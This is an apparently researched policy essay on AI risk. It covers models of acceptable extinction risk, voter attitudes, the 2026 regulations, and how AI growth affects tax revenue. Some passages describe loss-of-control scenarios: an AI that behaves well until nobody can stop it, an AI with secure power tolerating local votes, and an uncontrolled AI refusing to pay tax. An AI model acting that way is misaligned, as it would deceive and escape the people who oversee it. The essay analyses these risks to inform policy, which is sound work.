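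Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result for an AI that will not change course as the side effects of growth build up. Extinction is eventually certain even if the risk rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and in their main case the planner should never accept such an AI. An AI that corrected itself would reduce the danger, but people would rely on its caution instead of their own.

If humans keep control, the people who control the AI may still not want what everyone else wants. According to the formula, the very rich should be the most cautious, since they gain least from more consumption. But Growiec and Prettner think the leaders of AI companies and governments seem unusually willing to take existential risks, and may also feel forced to by competition. Society could become richer and more cautious while a few people kept taking these risks for everyone.

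### What the models leave out

Utility in these models depends only on consumption and survival. With γ = 2, people who consume ten times today's average have a utility of 6.9, out of a maximum of 7, even if they have no influence over anything. The formula therefore leaves out what people would lose by becoming rich but powerless. If they care about governing themselves, the acceptable risk of losing control is lower than the formula implies.

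The models also fit Americans better than the rest of the world. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and most of them would presumably disagree that their lives are no better than death. Still, the formula reasonably implies that someone who consumes a quarter of the American average should accept up to a 40% risk to double their consumption, compared with 7.7% for the average American. If abundance reached only a few people, many others would still have good reason to accept the risk.

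Discounting matters most when the harm comes long after the loss of control. Suppose a takeover raises growth to 30% but makes eventual extinction certain. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 5%, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts this if extinction is at least 118 years away. At 0.2%, extinction has to be more than 3,500 years away. A government that discounts heavily could therefore choose to give up control and leave the consequences to later generations. But if the harm came three years after the loss of control, a 3% discount rate would reduce its weight by only about 9%.

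Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution, however. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. Expecting extinction can also make people less willing to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) treats the risk of extinction, like the risk of individual death, as a reason to discount the future, and people who discount the future more have less reason to make sacrifices for it.

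Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on safety, even if people disagree about distant generations. They think democratic governments can't rely on arguments about the far future, because these would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

Those people have the strongest objection to delay, since some of them will die waiting. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths in a world of 8 billion, or 0.5% of the population. Leaving aside the lost consumption, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would justify the wait, but reducing it from 1% to 0.9% would not. Jones treats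 a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should be willing to wait longer.

The hardest part to estimate is how much a delay would reduce the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building better AI. Using the AI Futures Project's judgments, Gan starts from a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control if development runs at full speed and takes 18 months. In the model, a regulator wants to limit the risk in every month but can allow at most a year's delay before a rival catches up.

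The company could spend the delay on safety research and then follow its original development schedule. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it would need only an eighth of its computers to do research that would have taken half of them a year earlier. It could use many of the others for more safety work. This plan would lower the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

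That result requires safety research to be fairly productive. To meet the monthly risk limit, the company has to halve the danger of its final model almost six times. Even with all its computers working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so together they take about 17 of the 30 months the project can last. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The regulator would then have to accept more danger or let the rival catch up, a choice that Jones's single planner never faces.

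## Whether prosperity or disruption makes voters demand regulation

Jones's planner grows more cautious as people get richer, but voters might react to wealth differently. For example, a bookkeeper might be asked to support a law that would delay powerful new AI systems. If their income has doubled, they may feel rich enough to accept the delay, or they may trust the companies that made them richer and see no reason to interfere. If AI has taken their job, they may want strict rules, or they may put growth and new jobs first. A frightening accident on the news might change their mind whatever they earn.

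Researchers have studied most of these reactions, though mainly in workplace safety, pollution and climate change. They have tested the idea that comfort makes voters complacent the least, because no democracy has become rich as fast as one might during an AI boom.

### Whether richer people want more safety

Economists often estimate what people would pay for safety from the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life*, used this method for the United States between 1940 and 1980 and estimated that when income per head rose by 1%, the value people placed on their lives rose by 1.5–1.7%. At that rate, a doubling of income would roughly triple the value of a life, and people would spend a growing share of their income on safety. The estimate falls between the rises that Jones's formula implies, which are about 1.2% if γ is 1 and 2.2% if γ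 is 2.

Other estimates are much lower. VoxEU lists three literature reviews that put the figure at only 0.5–0.6%, so doubling income would raise the value of a life by 40–50%. Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure income. In the simulations VoxEU describes, a 10% rise in the hourly wage raises the value of a life by 17%, but a 10% rise in total earnings raises it by only 6%.

Either way, richer people want more safety. But these figures come from risks that workers know about and can partly avoid, such as falling off a scaffold. No one can reduce their exposure to an AI takeover by changing jobs, and most people have never had to decide how much they would pay to reduce that risk.

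### What the 2008 recession did to concern about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison, since everyone shares the risk, few people can see it directly, and reducing it is expensive. Americans became more sceptical about it after the 2008 financial crisis, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the economy was the cause.

Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011) found that when unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched Google less often for "global warming", were less likely to believe it was happening and were less willing to support policies against it. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) concluded that economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the decline in belief. Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, followed the same Americans over time and found that each extra percentage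 point of local unemployment made people in the labour force three to five percentage points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found that economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny climate change.

Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz disagree. They surveyed 1,043 Americans in 2008 and again in 2011, and compared changes in respondents' views with changes in their finances and the local economy. They found little evidence that either kind of hardship weakened people's belief in climate change or lowered its priority for them. People seemed instead to follow signals from politicians. In E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, Leiserowitz expected climate attitudes to hold steady in a later downturn, even as voters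 paid more attention to the economy. Kahn thought support for costly policies might fall in the short term.

Meyer's result may explain some of the disagreement. If unemployment mainly affects the views of people who have or want a job, a sample that includes retired people will show a weaker effect. But the size of the effect is still uncertain, because two studies that followed individuals through the same recession reached different answers.

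*Supporting environmental protection in good and bad economic circumstances* (Böhmelt and Zhang, 2023) found that left-wing people generally support environmental protection more than others do, and that this difference was larger when their finances were good. The paper used a German survey that questioned the same voters up to 18 times between 2013 and 2018, along with American and European data. Böhmelt and Zhang's explanation is that people who already want costly rules find it easier to support them when they can afford them. If so, a boom would strengthen support for AI safety mainly among people who were already worried about it.

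Hardship could increase support for regulating AI even though it reduced support for regulating carbon. A steelworker in a recession may see climate rules as a threat to their job, whereas a bookkeeper competing with AI may see a rule that slows AI as protection. Support for regulating AI might fall again once AI had replaced most workers. If households lived on payments funded by taxes on AI, slowing AI could reduce their income, much as climate rules could reduce the steelworker's.

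### Whether disasters lead to new laws

People who work on AI risk sometimes hope that a serious but survivable accident would alert the public to the danger. Kahn tested a similar idea in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007), which covers five disasters, including the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He looked at 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002, 15 of them on bills that responded to one of the disasters.

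Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on those 15 bills than on other environmental bills in the same year. They were also more likely to miss the vote, which Kahn suggests let some opponents of regulation avoid opposing it in public. The sponsors of these bills had voted for the environment 73% of the time, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. Kahn thinks they used the moment to propose more ambitious laws, which were harder to pass. The disasters therefore probably hadn't made Congress hostile to regulation.

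Disasters seem to help regulation pass most when a proposal is already waiting. Congress had been stuck on an oil spill liability law since 1975. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the House passed one by 375 votes to 5. But the opportunity doesn't last long. Newspaper coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years, and mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings fell from 52 in 1979–80 to three in 1987–88.

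Disasters in other fields don't reliably lead to stronger policies either. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* compared 85 countries over eight years and found that more frequent or deadlier natural disasters generally did not lead to better policies for reducing the risk. In 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Earlier mining disasters had led to new laws, but two years after the explosion, the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, complained that this one had not.

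Safety can improve without a new law, because companies and inspectors also react to disasters. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates in a state's mines were 18–80% lower in the second year after a disaster there, while productivity was 11% lower. By standard estimates of the value of life and the cost of injuries, the lost output was worth two and a half times as much as the extra safety. That calculation might be very different for AI, because the next accident could be far worse than the last.

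A loss of control may also give no such warning, if the AI behaves well until nobody can stop it.

### What people fear about AI

Erdil and Barnett at Epoch AI predicted that public opinion would change profoundly once waves of automation had put many people out of work. Americans have already become more wary, without layoffs on that scale. Napolitan News Service (2025) reported that in July 2025, 48% of registered voters thought AI was good for America and 28% thought it was bad, but by December the figures were 41% and 40%. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among young adults was still rising in June, as was worry about job losses.

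Opinion could shift back, though. Napolitan's June 2023 figures were 35% to 34%, so the fall in late 2025 only reversed an earlier improvement.

Jobs are the most common worry. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll described by Konduparty (2026), 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports a survey of 1,533 workers in which 51% said the gains from AI would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, while just 6% expected workers to be the main beneficiaries.

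Worry about losing control is harder to measure because the answers depend so much on the question. Quartz reports that in August 2025, 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses from AI, 67% thought it would have uncontrollable consequences and 58% thought it could put humanity's future at risk. But in a 2026 Anthropic survey summarised by The Decoder, 64% were concerned about job losses and only 27% about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the least common fear on the list. People more readily agree that something could happen than count it among their own fears, and "uncontrollable consequences" could cover almost anything, including mass unemployment.

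The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, criticizes the firm in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) for giving this figure more prominence than a nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI in general. ITIF also objects to a political advertisement the firm tested, which told respondents that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. That objection is fair, because such a test measures how well an alarming claim persuades people, not what they already believed.

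Blue Rose also asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving technology companies incentives to out-innovate the rest of the world. Gizmodo took the results as a sign that the companies' case for growth was not convincing people. Respondents were weighing growth against protection from unemployment, so their answers don't show how much growth they would give up to keep AI under control.

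### What people say they would want in a world of plenty

One survey did ask Americans to imagine something close to abundance. Blue Rose asked 12,000 people to suppose that robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than humans, so that most people had no traditional job. Most respondents (67%) thought this would be mostly a bad thing, 21% thought it would be mostly good, and 13% were unsure. Ramamurti published the first results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, and *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives the exact wording and percentages.

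The wording probably pushed people towards the negative answer, because that answer said people need jobs for purpose and dignity. The positive answer mentioned only the freedom to pursue what matters to you. Neither mentioned wealth, better health or having to depend on the state.

A second question was how people should get an income if there were "plenty of goods and services" but very few jobs. Of the respondents, 39% chose a government job for anyone who wanted one, 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult, and only 6% wanted no general help from the government. Ramamurti also reports that respondents most often said all citizens should own equal shares of the robots and AI systems.

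These answers suggest that people would not be content with cheap goods alone. But the respondents were imagining the change from a world in which most adults are expected to work. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they officially retired, presumably because nobody expected them to work any more. If not working became normal, the 67% might shrink. The questions also described a world in which humans still decided who owned the machines, so the answers provide no evidence about what people would accept in exchange for control.

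### What voters did about data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres, the buildings that AI runs on, in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

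The results show that people will turn down an AI investment when they can see how it harms them. The results are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised. Many voters were also already unhappy with the economy. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 61% of Americans said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, and only 9% said they had become more affordable.

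A town that rejects a data centre doesn't make any AI system safer, because the company can build in the next county or abroad and run the same model there. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI research might slow down, which could give safety researchers more time. But voters who wanted lower electricity bills would have achieved this by accident, and they might drop their opposition if the company offered to pay those bills.

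Rules to protect jobs could, in some cases, do more to keep humans in control of AI. For example, a rule that hospitals must keep enough trained staff to work without AI would save jobs and help prevent gradual disempowerment. It would do nothing about a dangerous system inside an AI company's laboratory, where a sudden loss of control would probably begin. Neither would a tax on layoffs or a monthly payment to every citizen.

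### What governments did in 2026

In 2026, governments also tried to regulate the most powerful AI directly, long before any abundance.

| Measure | What it involves | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary on paper |
| US export controls, 12 June | Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models | Compulsory, but over by 1 July |
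| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | Voluntary |
| Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact", 30 November | Countries agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | Not yet agreed |

The June order says it doesn't create a licence. But after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Voters can't easily judge how well it works because the administration has refused to release information about it, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing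 Framework* (November 2026).

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to meet the accord's deadline. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Until those standards exist, it is hard to say what an auditor would check. The promise is voluntary, so a company could break it without breaking the law, though the events of June suggest the government might find another way to punish it.

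Britain has been more explicit about control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that humans must always stay in control, and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to get that agreement. A British law would probably have to wait, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

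Neither prosperity nor mass unemployment had arrived, so they can't have prompted these measures. New AI capabilities are a more likely cause. In April, Anthropic restricted access to one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. It released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department stepped in. Public wariness may have made it easier for politicians to act, but the rules on powerful models came from officials, and voters' clearest demands that year were about data centres.

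Regulating AI without waiting for voters to demand it has an advantage if people could lose control of AI early, because officials can act on evidence from inside AI companies that voters never see. But it also makes the rules easier to abandon. A president can drop a voluntary accord without asking Congress, and few voters would notice if the audits never happened.

### What the public could see, want and get in each order

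If humans lose control of AI before the economy speeds up, most people will have seen few effects of AI beyond higher electricity bills, new data centres and fewer openings for young workers. They will demand action on these problems and often get it. The laws that could have kept AI under control would have had to come earlier, from officials who understood the danger, with little pressure from voters. After control is lost, the public might keep winning local votes for years, because an AI whose power was secure would lose little by letting a town block a data centre on its farmland.

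Demand for regulation would probably be strongest if the boom and the loss of control came together. Millions of people might lose their jobs while a few owners became enormously rich, and the importance of AI would be obvious. But there would be very little time to pass laws. Congress acted quickly after the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump, and still took about two years to pass a law on toxic waste. Davidson forecast only about three years between partial and full automation. The first laws would probably deal with jobs and incomes, because those are what most people ask for, and passing them might take much of the time left for anything else.

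People would have the best chance to regulate AI if abundance came first, because they would have more money, more time and AI they could still correct. In *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs recommend proposing environmental measures in good economic times for similar reasons. It is less certain that people would use the chance. They would probably demand a share of the wealth and something useful to do, and a government could provide both without making AI any safer. If a few people owned obedient AI, voters might also find those owners harder to overrule than today's companies, although they could still try to tax them or break them up.

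The climate research suggests that wealth would do little to persuade people who had never worried about losing control of AI. A costly law to protect that control would therefore need either supporters before the boom began or an accident during the boom that frightened people but left them in control.

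## What each order does to public revenue

Even when voters want action, a government needs money for inspectors, safety research and people who lose their jobs to AI. Today most of that money comes from human work. Labour provides about three-quarters of American federal revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). An AI boom could therefore make a country much richer while shrinking the main thing its government taxes.

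### How output can grow faster than revenue

A simple formula shows why growth and revenue can part:

revenue = (labour tax rate × labour income) + (capital tax rate × capital income)

Suppose the government takes 25.9% of labour income and 15% of capital income. Both figures come from Dynan and colleagues, but the first is really the average federal tax rate on all the income of the richest fifth of American households, so the example is only illustrative. If the economy produces 100 and the labour share is 60%, revenue is:

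(0.259 × 60) + (0.15 × 40) ≈ 21.5

If the labour share then falls to 20% and output stays the same, revenue drops to 17.2. Output has to rise by about 25% to bring it back to 21.5.

That would balance the government's budget but leave households short. Wages would have fallen from 60 to 25, and the loss of 35 is larger than the government's entire revenue. The government could not replace the lost wages even if it stopped paying for everything else.

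Public revenue depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. The table shows what happens to revenue if the labour share falls from 60% to 20% over five years and tax rates stay the same.

| Growth per year | Output after five years | Revenue | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (At the start) | 100 | 21.5 | 60 |
| 3% | 116 | 19.9 | 23 |
| 10% | 161 | 27.7 | 32 |
| 30% | 371 | 63.8 | 74 |

At 30% growth, revenue triples and total wages also rise. At 10%, the government gains about 6 while workers lose 28. At 3%, both the government and workers lose. Public finances may therefore be under the most strain during a modest boom, when AI replaces workers quickly but output grows slowly. That could happen if AI took over office work years before robots multiplied, which is the sequence Davidson and Hadshar expect.

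The gap between tax rates on wages and on capital is partly a political choice. The top federal rate is 37% on wages, 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Much capital is also held in tax-advantaged retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

Dynan and colleagues base their 15% tax rate on AI's capital income on several rough assumptions. Returns on new investments that only just cover the cost of funding them are taxed at about 10%. Income from existing assets and unusually high profits are taxed at about 28%, because companies pay 21% and shareholders then pay roughly 9% of what remains (1 − 0.79 × 0.91 ≈ 0.28). If half of AI's capital income comes from each source, the average is 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion.

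### What faster growth would do to American debt

The Congressional Budget Office, which makes official projections for Congress, expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years. Dynan and colleagues compare that baseline with four scenarios in which Congress leaves its policies broadly unchanged.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the baseline |
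|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 49% lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 49% lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | The richest fifth, from capital only | 49% lower |

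In the first scenario, higher tax revenue contributes only 2 of the 39 points, because revenue rises slightly more than GDP. Another 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. The remaining 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, although higher interest rates offset part of this.

Spending lags partly because American state pensions rise only with prices once a person has retired, so pensioners do not share in later wage growth. The projections also assume that the budgets Congress sets each year, for things like defence, roads and research, rise only with inflation for the first ten years. In the first scenario, these budgets fall from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5%.

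Congress might not let that happen. Dynan and colleagues point out that these budgets haven't trended down relative to GDP for decades, and they suspect part of the improvement isn't real. If spending kept pace with the economy, as it usually has, most of the 39 points would disappear.

Debt falls further in the second scenario because rich households pay an average tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% overall. Greater inequality can therefore raise tax revenue, if rich households' extra income faces the same taxes as their current income.

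In the fourth scenario, growth rises by a full percentage point instead of half a point, and all of the extra income goes to capital. If the richest fifth earned that income from both work and capital, the extra growth would cut debt by 94% of GDP, nearly twice as much as half a point would, and debt would be smaller than it is today. But the government taxes the capital income at 15%, a rate 42% lower than it would charge on that mix. The lower rate almost exactly cancels the benefit of the second half-point of growth, and debt still reaches about 126% of GDP.

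Job losses barely affect these figures, because Dynan and colleagues assume that other labour or machines make up for the missing workers, and they leave out most of the cost of supporting people without jobs. Paying everyone $15,000 a year, for example, would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

None of the four scenarios comes close to abundance. Even in the fourth, GDP after 30 years is only about 35% higher than it would have been without the extra growth.

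### How large a windfall to expect soon

Near-term estimates are no more encouraging. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale modelled an economy that grows by 3.3% a year while the labour share falls. They found that AI could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. The deficit that year is likely to be $2.2 trillion, about ten times as much. The revenue gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

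Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports a better outcome in an earlier Yale model, where debt stopped growing as a share of the economy if productivity rose strongly without mass unemployment. Helping displaced workers reduced the improvement. According to Fortune (2026), the government would have to leave those workers without support to reverse the rise in debt completely.

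Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%, but that effects specific to AI could cancel more than half of that reduction. These effects include the shift to capital, the cost of income support, higher interest rates and an arms race that raises defence spending. AI might also lengthen lives, the benefit that does most to justify its risks in Jones's model, and the Treasury would then pay pensions for more years.

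Countries without leading AI companies could do worse. When a Portuguese accountancy firm replaces staff with an American AI service, some of the money it used to pay in wages becomes profit in the United States, where Portugal can't tax it. Free or cheaper AI services also make people better off without creating any income to tax. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over ten years, total tax revenue was roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and 15% lower in the least favourable. Subtracting the cost of modest support for displaced workers brought the loss to 28%.

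ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) disputes that the labour share will fall. It calculates that the share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in one year to push revenue below its starting level, and to about 21% by the tenth year to keep revenue below that level. The share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. ITIF also warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage the investment that makes workers more productive.

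The calculation has two flaws with opposite effects. ITIF's figures imply growth of more than 4% a year, which must include inflation, since the American economy has grown by only about 2% a year in real terms. With 2% growth, the same method implies that real revenue would stop growing over ten years if the labour share fell to about 39%, a much smaller drop than one to 21%. But the method also leaves out any extra tax on the profits that replace wages, which makes revenue look more fragile than it is.

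ITIF is probably right that revenue would hold up if AI resembled earlier technologies, because most people who lost their jobs would find others. But transformative AI could do those other jobs too, so the historical record provides little evidence of how it would affect revenue.

Existing taxes would also capture some of the gains. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that investors may owe capital gains tax when they sell their shares, and that Loudoun County in Virginia lowered its residents' tax burden in 2025 partly because of property taxes on data centres. Data centres are much easier to tax than software because they are hard to hide and can't move abroad. Towns that voted against data centres in November also turned down this kind of revenue.

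### Taxing consumption when work disappears

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes two stages in which governments would have to find new things to tax. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people own the machines and consume most of the output.

Higher taxes on wages wouldn't solve the problem. As the rate rises, people work less, and there are fewer wages to tax in the first place. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

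s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people adjust their work when their take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but only 18% when the labour share is 20%. Federal, state and local governments in the US together now collect about 25%.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption instead. If a tax adds 25% to every price, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages, profits or an inheritance. The tax also doesn't penalise saving. If the $100 would grow to $150 in ten years, the owner can buy $80 worth now or $120 worth later, the same 50% gain as without the tax. A 20% tax on the profit would cut the gain to 40%.

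For the same reason, they would tax a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaning service when a household buys it, but not the chips and robots that companies use in production. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise all current American tax revenue.

They would also tax rent more heavily, including the extra profit a company makes because it has no competitors. Rent is hard to identify, because high profits may also be a fair reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

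A government that relies on consumption and ordinary company taxes could collect very little from a very fast industrial boom. Owners pay a consumption tax only when they spend. If they put 90% of output into building more machines, a 37.5% tax on the other 10% would raise less than 4% of output. Ordinary company taxes might miss most of the rest, since companies can deduct much of what they invest.

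### Taxing AI as a harvest

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. Taxes on wages and human consumption then miss most of the economy, so the government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the tax rate to harvesting a forest, where cutting down too many trees this year leaves fewer to cut later.

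Suppose the AI starts with capital K. After paying for its own projects, it has G times as much at the end of each year. The government takes a fraction τ of this for people to consume, and the AI reinvests the rest. Counting the first year as year 0, people's consumption in year t is:

c = τ(1 − τ)^t × G^(t+1) × K

The first τ is the share people receive. The term (1 − τ)^t accounts for the reduction in taxable capital caused by earlier taxes.

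Korinek and Lockwood use logarithmic utility and give each year β times the weight of the year before. If β is 0.96, people discount the future by about 4% a year. G and K don't affect which tax rate is best, because the logarithm turns them into separate terms that the tax rate cannot change. Adding up the remaining terms over all future years leaves the government to maximise:

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

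A higher tax raises the first term, because people get more immediately, and lowers the second, because the AI has less capital to grow. The two effects balance when:

(1 − β)(1 − τ) = βτ

so the best tax rate is τ = 1 − β, or 4% if β is 0.96. More patient people would choose a lower rate. If β were 0.99, they would take only 1% a year and let the AI's capital grow faster.

A 4% tax on all of the AI's capital can take a much larger share of its growth. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, the tax takes $4.80, nearly a quarter of the $20 gain. A 20% tax would take $24 in the first year but leave the AI with $96, less than it started with. If growth continued at the same rate, the 4% tax would bring in more per year than the 20% tax by the tenth year.

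The result depends on the utility formula. If growth is still 20% but γ = 2, which makes extra consumption lose value faster, the best rate is about 11%. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to sacrifice for their future selves.

The calculation also assumes that people can collect the tax forever. If they thought there was a 10% chance each year of losing that power for good, they would have to multiply β by 0.9, which would lower it from 0.96 to about 0.86. The best rate would rise to nearly 14%. A government that doubts whether it can keep control should therefore tax at a higher rate while it can, even though this slows growth.

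### Whether a state could enforce the tax

In the model, the tax affects the AI only by leaving it less to invest. The AI never hides its capital, moves it abroad, lobbies for a lower rate or refuses to pay.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxation would mean much if humans were not in charge, and asks why an AI they did not control would let them tax it. If humans were still in charge, he would worry less than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most countries already tax capital, and in a world of plenty a tax that slowed investment a little would hardly matter. Taxing the owners might also persuade everyone else that the system was legitimate.

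Korinek and Lockwood note that a few human owners, already too rich to want to consume more, could reinvest nearly everything and leave just as little consumption to tax. These owners might fight a tax fiercely, but a court could still reach their companies, homes and bank accounts. They might also disagree with one another, and some might support the tax.

A state could not force an AI that nobody controls to pay tax. To do so, it would have to measure the AI's capital and be able to switch off its power or seize its data centres if it refused. A state that could do those things could still restrain the AI, so humans would not have lost control of it. If the state could not do them, any payments would be voluntary, and the AI could reduce or stop them. The tax policy in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is therefore for a world in which AI owns most of the economy but humans can still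 coerce it.

### What oversight costs

A government can pay people to test AI models without a windfall. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that in October 2026 the British government promised an extra £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release. Americans spend that much on data centres in less than two hours. Fortune puts the big cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at nearly a trillion dollars.

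The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the companies' money pays for buildings and chips, which the institute doesn't need to own in order to inspect AI. The institute's £120 million is roughly a hundredth of one per cent of what the British state spends in a year, so Britain could multiply that budget several times over without waiting for AI to make the country richer.

Qualified staff may be harder to get, because the institute has to compete for researchers with companies that pay some of the highest salaries in the world. If a leading researcher cost £1 million a year, the extra money would employ 120 of them for one year and leave nothing for computers.

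Access is another limit. The AI Security Institute is a research directorate inside a government department, and it works with Google DeepMind under a memorandum of understanding that lasts only as long as both sides want it to. Tests before release would also miss any model that a company used internally and never released, which may now be true of the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies can make governments depend on them in other ways. The institute's money is part of a package of around £600 million, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer the biosecurity part of the package up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits may well save lives, but a government that relied on them heavily might find it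 awkward to order either company to stop.

The most forceful government action of 2026 cost very little. In June, the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. This suggests that a lack of legal power and access limits oversight more than a lack of money does. But officials also need expert staff, without whom they would struggle to know which models to stop.

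Money becomes the main constraint on more ambitious precautions. In Jones's main case, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety each year. For the United States, that is more than $5 trillion, about 25 times the extra revenue Yale expects in 2030. It would also be expensive to keep enough trained people in hospitals, banks and power stations to run them without AI. A windfall could help pay for these precautions if it arrived in time.

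### Regulating before, during and after the boom

If humans could lose control before the economy accelerates, the government has to pay for precautions out of today's taxes. It can afford inspectors and a good deal of safety research. Precautions on the scale of Jones's estimates would require large tax rises or spending cuts to address a danger that most voters had not yet felt. The government could borrow and hope to repay the debt from the coming boom. But Dynan and colleagues expect faster growth to raise interest rates, and if the precautions failed, there might be no boom to tax.

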